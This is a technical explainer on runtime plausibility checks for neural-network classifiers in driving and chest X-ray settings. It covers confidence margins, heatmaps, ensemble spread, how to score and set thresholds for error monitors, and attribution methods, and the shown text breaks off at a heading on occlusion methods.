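# Plausibility checks on neural-network classifiers at run time: heatmaps, output width and regularisation

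## What counts as a plausibility check

A plausibility check is an automatic test of whether a single output of a system is credible enough to act on when the right answer is unknown. Engineers have long built such tests into machines that depend on sensors. They now want the same for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of the work concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as camera images or chest X-rays into categories. A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside the network in operation and raises an alarm when a check fails.

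Plausibility tests on a conventional sensor are simple. A thermometer in an engine's cooling circuit can illustrate three of them, using invented numbers. A reading of 400 °C fails a range test, since no working engine has coolant that hot. A jump from 80 °C to 110 °C within a tenth of a second fails a rate-of-change test, since that much liquid cannot heat up so fast. A reading of 85 °C is plausible on its own, but it fails a comparison test if a second thermometer a few centimetres away reads 40 °C. Physics sets the limit in each case, and an engineer can write it down before the machine runs.

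The approach carries over to some robots. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. An emergency brake in a car is harder to monitor. It should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle, and a laser distance can't distinguish the two. A camera image contains the difference, but no simple rule about pixel values captures it, which is why the car uses a neural network. The monitor therefore has to check the network's answer, such as "pedestrian". It can't check whether the answer is out of range, because every category is permitted, or rely on sudden changes to reveal errors, because the correct answer may change from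 one image to the next. Often the car also has no second instrument to confirm that something is a pedestrian.

### Scores, probabilities and the margin

A classifier ends in a list of numbers, one score (or logit) for each category, and its decision is the category with the highest score. A formula named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

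With invented scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "post", the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The margin is the distance between the score for the decision and the threshold or rival score at which the decision would change. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2.

Some inputs belong to several categories at once. A chest X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so each finding gets its own probability p and its own threshold t. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) work with networks of this type in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and compute the margin as logit(p) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The network flags a finding when the margin is positive. If the probability were 0.30 and the threshold 0.20, the margin would be −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54, and the network would flag the finding even though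 its probability is below 50%.

Accepting any output whose probability exceeds, say, 0.95 is not a sufficient check, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −10 give the same 0.867 as before, though they may mean that the input holds little evidence for any listed category. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds that softmax presupposes a closed world in which only the listed categories exist, so its values don't give the probability that the decision is correct. For example, a classifier whose only categories are pedestrian, cyclist and post must assign a dog on the road to one of them.

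Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, note that networks with standard training tend to be overconfident, giving probabilities that are too high, and that a very common design can give arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from the training data. That design uses rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and replace negative values with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so the differences between scores typically grow in proportion to the distance once an input is far enough out in a given direction. Doubling the example scores to 8, 4 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.867 to 0.982, even though the input is no clearer.

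The margin still has some value. Chapagai and colleagues found that confidence was the most reliable of the error signals they compared, though still a modest one. It requires no extra computation because the network already produces it. A more elaborate check has to provide information that the margin doesn't.

### Two senses of "plausible"

Safety engineers call a network's output plausible when it is credible enough to act on. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list "lack of plausibility" among five weaknesses of networks in automated driving. Their examples are pedestrians of impossible size or in physically impossible positions, and they also include misplaced confidence in this category. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, adopt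 the category and turn it into the safety goal of applying plausibility checks to perception outputs, so that a false obstacle does not trigger a wrong manoeuvre.

Researchers who study explanations apply the word "plausibility" to a heatmap, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the network's output. A procedure that computes a heatmap is called an attribution method. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) defines plausibility as how visually convincing the heatmap is to a person. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, measures it as agreement with what human experts have marked. A plausible heatmap for pneumonia highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see the disease.

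A heatmap can look plausible even when the network's decision is wrong. Suppose a network flags pneumonia in a patient who does not have it, and the heatmap highlights the lower right lung. A radiologist would find the location sensible, but acting on the flag would mean treating a healthy person. Chapagai and colleagues often found such cases. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 64% of flags from their convolutional network (the standard design for images) were wrong, yet the heatmaps of wrong flags were about as concentrated on the chest as those of correct ones. Some of the "wrong" flags were probably correct, because software had extracted the labels from written reports and missed some findings. But wrong flags also had plausible heatmaps at the other sites, where panels of radiologists had supplied the labels. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a network raises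 a confident false alarm only when part of the image has features it strongly associates with the disease, and those features lie inside the chest, where real disease would also be.

Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network actually used. Lago and colleagues, who also call it fidelity, describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this background scores badly against a radiologist's outline of the tumour, but it is faithful and is the one a developer would want to see.

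Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones; if the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Another deletes the pixels the heatmap marks as most important and records how far accuracy falls. Nielsen and colleagues object that deletion produces images with sharp artificial contrasts, which were absent from the training data. In their experiments, the deletion test and a test that inserts the important pixels into a blank image gave contradictory rankings of attribution methods. They prefer to add a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measure the loss of accuracy, but they report no consensus on the best measure.

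Even a faithful heatmap would not settle whether a decision is right, because a faithful heatmap of a mistaken decision shows the evidence behind the mistake. The heatmaps of Chapagai and colleagues passed the test with random weights. Randomising the final layer alone lowered the average correlation with the original maps to 0.03 for the convolutional network, so the maps did depend on what the network had learned. But they did not separate its right flags from its wrong ones.

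### Why a person with heatmaps is not a monitor

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, describe a runtime safety monitor as a component that runs in parallel with the network, observes its inputs, internal values or outputs, and triggers an alert without modifying the network. A person looking through heatmaps does not fit this description, because a camera that takes 30 images a second leaves only 33 milliseconds to check each one. A person also applies no fixed rule, so a safety engineer cannot set an alarm threshold or predict how many wrong decisions will go undetected.

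A more serious problem is that viewers judge whether the heatmap is convincing, which is the wrong sense of "plausible". Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

Safety engineers do use heatmaps this way, but before release. Sämann and colleagues place expert reading of heatmaps under offline testing and verification. An expert might discover, for example, that a network recognises pedestrians only by certain body parts, and would therefore miss a person whose legs are behind a parked car. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, uses the phrase "plausibility checks" for heatmaps under offline verification, and lists plausibility in the sense of consistency with constraints separately, under monitoring in operation. Offline work helps developers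 understand the network as a whole, but it does not assess the network's output on each new image in operation. A heatmap becomes part of a monitor once a program reduces it to a number and compares that number with a limit. Ferreira and colleagues mention one such design, which compares the pattern of the map with patterns from training images of the same category.

### What a check compares the output with

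Surveys sort monitors in several ways. Schotschneider and colleagues classify them by whether they tap the network's input, internal values or output. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, cites a division into methods based on confidence, predicted performance, inconsistency and past experience. Someone who has to interpret an alarm benefits more from knowing what the monitor compares the output with.

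A heatmap check compares the parts of the input that the heatmap highlights with the parts where the evidence should be. If a classifier flags an enlarged heart, for example, the heatmap should highlight the region of the heart, and the check raises an alarm if it highlights an unexpected region instead.

Checks on output width compare a classifier's output with the outputs of other credible models. Many different networks usually fit the training data about equally well. A monitor can run several of these on the same input, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and measure how far the answers spread. For example, five networks might give similar probabilities, such as 0.91, 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.89, or widely different ones, such as 0.95, 0.40, 0.88, 0.15 and 0.70 (all invented figures). The wide spread raises an alarm, which means that the training data do not settle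 the answer.

Other checks compare the output with outside knowledge or with recorded behaviour. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) names the laws of physics and databases of facts as sources of such knowledge. Willers and colleagues give the rule that a pedestrian will probably not disappear within a few milliseconds. In the simulations of *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor that follows objects over time caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception system itself did not signal, including one in which a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the output. Comparison with earlier images matters here because, as *TRIM* points out, a missed object may leave no output at all, and then there is no score to test and no heatmap to compute. Recorded behaviour can also mean the network's activations, which are its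 internal values. A monitor for these values stores their usual ranges during training and raises an alarm when a new input drives them outside those ranges.

Regularisation belongs to none of these groups and is not a check, because it does not assess individual outputs. It discourages extreme or needlessly complicated solutions during training, for instance through a penalty on large weights. Sämann and colleagues therefore discuss it under data preparation and network training, separately from online monitoring. However, it does change the outputs that a check assesses. Suppose one training run yields scores of 8, 4 and 0 for an image, and a second run with a stronger penalty yields 4, 2 and 0. Both networks give the same category the highest score, but its probability is 0.982 in the first and 0.867 in the second, so only the first output passes a check that requires 0.95. Training can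 also affect heatmaps. Nielsen and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand noise may produce more convincing maps without producing more faithful ones.

### The errors and where they come from

Schotschneider and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error.

- Errors on familiar inputs. The input comes from the same source as the training data and the network still gets it wrong. Ferreira and colleagues quote an accuracy of close to 91% for the best model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at the time of their survey. That leaves about nine wrong answers in a hundred with nothing unusual going on.
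- Errors on unfamiliar inputs. These include objects outside the network's categories, such as the dog above, and known objects under new conditions, such as fog, a different camera, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images date from summer.
- Errors on deliberately altered inputs. An attacker puts a sticker on a traffic sign or paints lines on a road so that the network fails with high confidence. Such an attack is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor as well, and an attacker who knows of the monitor can target it directly.

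Schotschneider and colleagues judge that no single monitor covers all three. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, and they want designers to judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches.

Willers and colleagues at Bosch trace the errors to what they call safety concerns, underlying issues that may harm the safety of a system. A concern produces a weakness in the network, and a particular situation triggers the weakness and leads to a wrong output. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, the concern is brittleness. An adversarial patch in the scene causes the network to miss a stop sign, and the car may fail to stop. The 2020 list had nine concerns. The revision has fourteen, in four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its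 evaluation. The last column of the table shows which concerns the 2020 paper proposed to reduce with reliable confidence information or with heatmaps and similar aids.

| Concern in the 2020 list | Counterpart in the 2024 revision | Remedy related to checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data approximate the real world poorly | Four concerns: limits of specifying the operating domain, gaps in covering it, data biases, domain mismatch | Confidence |
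| Distribution shifts over time | Same | Confidence |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Same | Heatmaps |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Same | Confidence |
| Unreliable confidence information | Challenges of quantifying uncertainty | Confidence, heatmaps |
| Brittleness | Same | Confidence |
| Test data not separate from training data | Leakage in the development cycle | None |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Same | None |
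| Metrics neglect safety | Performance evaluation blind to safety | None |
| (absent) | Idiosyncrasies of model building | (absent) |
| (absent) | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | (absent) |

The three rows marked "None" cover leaked test data, bad labels and unsuitable metrics, which no monitor repairs. Worse, these faults distort the figures people use to judge the monitor itself.

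### Four claims a check might support

An alarm, or its absence, can support claims of very different strength. In an invented example, a network makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. A monitor raises an alarm on 200 of these decisions, 60 of them wrong, and accepts the other 800, 40 of them wrong.

The weakest claim is that *the output is unusual*. To support it, a monitor needs only a record of normal operation, not the correct answers. All 200 alarms may be accurate in this sense, even though the classifier's decision was correct in 140 of those cases.

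To claim that *the output is probably wrong*, the builder needs labelled cases that connect alarms with errors. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of an error from 10% to 30%. That is useful, but an output with an alarm is still more likely right than wrong, so even this monitor does not literally justify the claim.

A *bound on errors among accepted outputs* means that the error rate in future use stays below a given limit, with a given level of confidence, provided that new inputs resemble the sample. The 5% error rate among the 800 accepted decisions is not a bound, because it only describes one sample. Ferreira and colleagues describe networks that learn to reject doubtful inputs as well as to classify. Rejection may well lower the error rate among the remaining inputs, but establishing a bound requires a separate statistical argument.

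Nothing in the example supports the claim "this output is correct" for any one of the 800 accepted decisions, 40 of which are wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety in autonomous systems, likewise says that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee. Formal verification can prove stated properties of the network, for example that no small change to the pixels of an image will alter the decision. But a network with that property can still be wrong about the image and all its near copies. To establish that a particular answer is true, a system needs some other source that can determine the answer. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore pairs the network with a separate safety layer that engineers can verify, and the guarantee comes from that layer.

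## Measuring a check and setting its alarm threshold

To test a check on decisions with known answers, the builder first defines what counts as a failure, then collects labelled decisions that include failures, scores the check on them, compares it with the network's own confidence, chooses an alarm threshold, and decides what the system does when an alarm goes off.

### Defining and collecting failures

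For a classifier, a failure is usually any wrong decision. Other tasks need a convention for what counts as a failure. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network that predicts a steering angle is always slightly off, so someone has to decide how large an error counts. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. A match required the overlap between the drawn box and the true box to be at least 70% of the total area they cover together. Many applications require only 50%, which would have given the same network fewer failures.

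Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that it is misleading to test a check on whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, even though such a test needs no record of which decisions were wrong. In the runway study, a monitor detected nearly all unfamiliar inputs but was poor at detecting wrong decisions. Dario and colleagues added artificial noise to 2,212 test images and ran a monitor that compares four properties of each image, such as brightness, with their usual range in the training data. At the mildest noise level the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, but the network had located the runway correctly in 68% of them, so about two in three alarms were false. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable as a precaution if such noise is rare.

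The labelled decisions must come from data that the network did not train on. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues note in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* that the network's weak points may not show up in the training set, because training reduces errors there. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are too similar.

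A good network makes few errors, and builders often manufacture more. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this for a classifier of road signs. Their haze formula blends each pixel x with a haze colour C,

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but haze). A second formula blurs the image. Five strengths of each would give 25 combinations, and the builder records the classifier's accuracy on every one.

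Manufactured failures only show how a check performs on the kinds of damage the builder thought of. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that no representative sample exists of inputs outside a system's intended scope, so a builder can measure a detector's false alarms and compare it with other detectors but cannot measure its absolute detection rate. The paper makes an exception for simple conditions with known frequencies. If half of all out-of-scope use consists of driving outside Germany, and the system detects this 99% of the time, it detects at least 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

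### Scoring the check

Most checks produce a score and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates correct decisions from wrong ones, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random correct decision scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct decisions that raise a false alarm at each threshold.

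In an invented example, a check scores five decisions. Three are correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. They form six pairs of one correct and one wrong decision. The correct decision scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted decisions (the "risk") against the acceptance rate (here called "coverage"). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it by sorting the decisions by score, accepting them one at a time from the top, and noting the error rate after each. For the five decisions, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under the curve is their mean, 0.20, and lower is better. A random order would average 0.40, the network's overall error rate. The best possible order puts both errors last and gives 0.13.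 According to *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023), the best possible curve stays at zero until the acceptance rate equals the network's accuracy, here 60%.

A single confident error can distort this area. Suppose the top-ranked decision is wrong, the next three are correct and the last is wrong. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet the area is 0.50, worse than random order, because the first error counts as a 100% error rate and weighs on every rate after it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the accepted errors by all decisions instead of by the accepted ones. With accuracy a, the area under this generalised curve is

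(1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

It is 0.20 for the distorted order, the same as for a random order, and 0.12 for the original five decisions.

The formula also shows that the area depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the check. With an AUROC of 0.9, the area is 0.014 for a network that is right 90% of the time and 0.002 for one that is right 98% of the time. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve may be lower even if its failures are no easier to detect. The paper recommends measures such as AUROC for comparing different classifiers.

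### What the check adds to confidence

A check's value depends on how much better it and the margin work together than the margin alone. An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough to justify installing it. For example, a check that doubled the margin would rank decisions exactly as the margin does, so it would have the same AUROC and catch nothing new.

Chapagai and colleagues ran this comparison on their chest X-ray classifiers. They fitted a logistic model that estimates the probability that a decision is correct from two scores, the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for slightly altered copies of the image. They then refitted the model with a third score, computed from heatmaps, and compared the two versions on patients whose data had not been used to fit either. The results ruled out a gain in AUROC above 0.011 from adding the heatmap score. In five of the six combinations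 of network and site, the margin alone had an AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685 for positive findings. At two hospitals in Hanoi, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%.

A confidence threshold lets confident errors through. Scholz and colleagues regard these as the most critical errors, since a system would hardly rely on a low-confidence output. They trained a second network to recognise inputs on which the first has a high loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct category. In one experiment they set the limit at a loss of 0.1, so the second network learned to reject inputs for which p was below about 0.90. The first network misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 test images of clothing. The second rejected 3,709 images, and 208 errors remained among the rest. Rejecting the same number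 at random would have left about 750. A builder should also compare such a monitor with a confidence threshold that rejects equally many images, because random rejection is the weakest baseline.

### Choosing the threshold

AUROC does not account for how common errors are, but the probability that an alarm is correct depends heavily on it. In an invented example, a network makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. The check catches 140 of the errors (70%) and raises false alarms on 980 of the 9,800 correct decisions (10%), so one in eight of its 1,120 alarms is right. The system accepts the other 8,880 decisions, an acceptance rate of 88.8%, and 60 of them are wrong. The error rate therefore falls from 2% among all decisions to about 0.7% among accepted ones.

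The table shows variations of the example. The first three rows have the same threshold but different numbers of errors. The last two have 200 errors again, with different thresholds.

| Case (invented) | Wrong decisions | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Acceptance rate | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 140 | 980 | 12.5% | 88.8% | 0.68% |
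| Errors ten times rarer | 20 | 14 | 998 | 1.4% | 89.9% | 0.07% |
| Errors five times more common | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 43.8% | 84.0% | 3.6% |
| Threshold with fewer alarms | 200 | 100 | 294 | 25.4% | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| Threshold with more alarms | 200 | 180 | 2,940 | 5.8% | 68.8% | 0.29% |

When errors become ten times rarer, only one alarm in 72 is right, although the check is as good as before. A test set with an artificially high share of failures therefore makes alarms look much more trustworthy than they will be in use.

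Moving the threshold to catch more errors also causes more false alarms, and the number of false alarms per additional error caught rises. Going from 294 false alarms to 980 catches 40 more errors, at 17 false alarms for each. Going from 980 to 2,940 catches another 40, at 49 each. That last step makes sense only if a missed error does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. This ratio of harms has to come from an analysis of the system, because no statistical measure provides it.

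Many papers set the threshold by a fixed rule, such as accepting 95% of valid inputs. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many errors the check misses. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes a full search instead. The builder scores a labelled tuning set, sorts it by score, picks a measure of quality, computes that measure at every possible cut, and sets the threshold just beyond the best cut.

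Dang and colleagues first set the threshold using F1, a common measure that is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 runs, this led to a threshold that rejected every sample in the evaluation set. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of right and wrong decisions in the tuning sets. In the invented check, with 2% errors, F1 is highest for the threshold with the fewest alarms. If 90% of the tuning set were errors, rejecting everything would score 0.95 and beat all three thresholds in the table. Dang and colleagues tried duplicating the rarer kind of decision, and also tried replacing F1 with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions accepted. That mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

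It also matters which threats the tuning set contains. A builder who tunes and then tests a monitor on fog assumes that the threat is known in advance. Dang and colleagues designed their experiments around this assumption, comparing tuning sets with and without the test threat, and with and without a pool of other threats. If builders knew exactly which threats to expect, they would normally train the network on them, so a monitor is mainly needed for threats they can't predict.

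A threshold can also fail at a new site even when the scores still rank cases well. Chapagai and colleagues saw this with a classifier's own thresholds, tuned at the hospital that supplied the training data. On X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the convolutional network still ranked patients with and without edema (fluid in the lungs) well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but the share of edema cases it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. An alarm threshold is also a fixed cutoff on a score, so setting one for a new site requires a fresh set of labelled decisions. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance, using logs from operation.

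### How many errors a low miss rate needs

The check in the invented example missed 60 of 200 errors, or 30%. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 24% and 37%. Safety claims usually concern much lower miss rates, and demonstrating those takes more evidence than builders may expect.

To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1% of errors, it must be tested on about 300 independent known errors and catch them all. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the check would catch n such errors in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. In general, if the check catches all n errors, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n.

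Testing a check requires many classifier errors, which are rare. At a 2% error rate, collecting 300 errors takes about 15,000 labelled decisions. At 0.2% it takes 150,000, so a check on a more accurate network is harder to test. If the check misses one error, the requirement rises to 473 errors, or almost 24,000 decisions at the 2% rate.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, that they resemble the errors in future use, and that the builder did not use them to choose the threshold. Three hundred failures from one foggy approach to one runway would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent failures. A limit calculated from failures in artificial haze may not hold in real haze.

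### Responding to an alarm

The value of an alarm depends on what the system does next. Ferreira and colleagues survey the options, and each has a weakness. A simpler controller that does not rely on the network can take over, but such a controller is hard to design for tasks that depend on vision. A human driver can take over, which is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed. The vehicle can brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

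Milder responses try to improve the answer. The system can consult a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. It can also report a broader category, such as "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck. Vardal and colleagues propose graded safety levels based on the accuracy the network achieved under similar degradation. In their example, the system operates normally if that accuracy was above 90% and makes an emergency stop if it was below 20%.

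How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on what the system does when an alarm goes off. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the hypothetical check would raise an alarm more than three times a second. Falling back to a broader category that often might be tolerable, but emergency braking would not be.

### Hazards avoided and availability lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that include these consequences. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. In the simplest version, every error is equally hazardous, every false alarm reduces availability equally, and each measure is a count divided by the number of decisions. The original invented example then has a safety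 gain of 140/10,000 = 0.014, a residual hazard of 0.006 and an availability cost of 0.098. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, 0.02.

The full version scores what happens to the system afterwards. Guerin and colleagues show the difference in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Scored image by image, the monitor looked excellent, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Scored by accidents and driving time, it had figures of 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800, which means it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%.

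Much of that loss comes from how the car responds to an alarm. In the simulation, an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm took away nearly all the driving time. A car that could slow down and resume would lose less. The image-by-image count does not measure the effect of the response.

A false alarm can even create a hazard. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones that must land in an emergency. It rejects candidate landing zones, and if none remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when zones were judged separately but 0.108 when the measure was where the drone ended up, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

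The runway study by Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the measures. Without a monitor, the network failed on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. The study then combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the image properties and the network's internal values. Together they cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311. The hazard fell largely because the system accepted only 59% of the images, and 18% of those were still failures, hardly fewer than without monitors. The monitors for position and attitude and for image properties were each right in about 22% of their alarms, little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor for internal values was right in 38%. Dario and colleagues judge the remaining availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

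A monitor that never raises an alarm has an availability cost of zero, so a low availability cost proves little on its own. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor built from readable fuzzy rules. These rules link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to the reliability of a car's object detector. Missed objects counted as hazardous only if they were stopped cars in the vehicle's path. The table gives the results for these hazardous misses.

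| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

In Salvi and colleagues' figures, their monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, although they conclude that it can improve safety without compromising availability. The neural network caught most of them, but only by raising false alarms on 77% of the images. The data also can't support fine comparisons between monitors. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same images, but here the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. With roughly 2,300 test images, that is around ten hazardous misses, whereas supporting a claim of "under 1% missed" would take 300.

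## Turning a heatmap into a number

Anyone building a heatmap check has to choose an attribution method and a formula that turns each heatmap into a score. Both choices affect which decisions raise an alarm.

### Input gradients and relevance propagation

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and the heatmap shows their sizes. One backward pass computes all the derivatives, but it requires access to the network's internals.

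An input gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly. Samek, Binder and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that this does not explain the decision itself. Suppose a score is 3a + b, where pixel a is 0 and pixel b is 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a looks more important, yet the whole score of 2 comes from b. Gradients can also be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the image with random noise added. Another variant, integrated gradients, accumulates them along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real one.

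Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards, and each neuron j passes its relevance R_j to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij (activation times weight):

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel values add up to the score. In the example above, b would receive 2 and a would receive 0. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so the two inputs would receive 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. A small constant in the denominator prevents this, but then the pixel values no longer add up exactly to the score.

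Relevance propagation needs access to every weight and activation, and a suitable rule for each type of layer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. Seven of the networks were transformers or related designs, which process an image as a set of patches. The team could apply the transformer version of relevance propagation to only one of these seven, because the published software had no specific rules for the others.

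### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In many networks, average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean, and a linear layer computes the class score as a weighted sum of these means plus a constant, the bias. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, apply the same weights to the grids before averaging. The result is the class activation map

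M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v),

where A_k(u, v) is the value of feature map k in cell (u, v) and w_k is its weight for the category. The map shows where the evidence for the category lies. It costs almost nothing, because the network has already computed the feature maps in reaching its decision. Chapagai and colleagues obtained the maps for all 14 findings of their convolutional network from one forward pass.

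Networks with different final layers need changes first. Zhou and colleagues removed layers and retrained, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by replacing the weight w_k with the derivative of the class score with respect to feature map k, averaged over all cells. It then sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the category. The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

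Both kinds of map are coarse. In the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues, the map of a 320 × 320 pixel image is a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and software has to interpolate the map before comparing it with an anatomical outline. Grad-CAM also works better on some network designs than others. In the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object in 98% of images for a standard convolutional network. For a transformer with a simplified form of attention, it did so in 55% of images, compared with 61% for a random point.

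### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. In their basic form they need no access to the network's internals, so a builder can apply them to a network supplied as a closed product.

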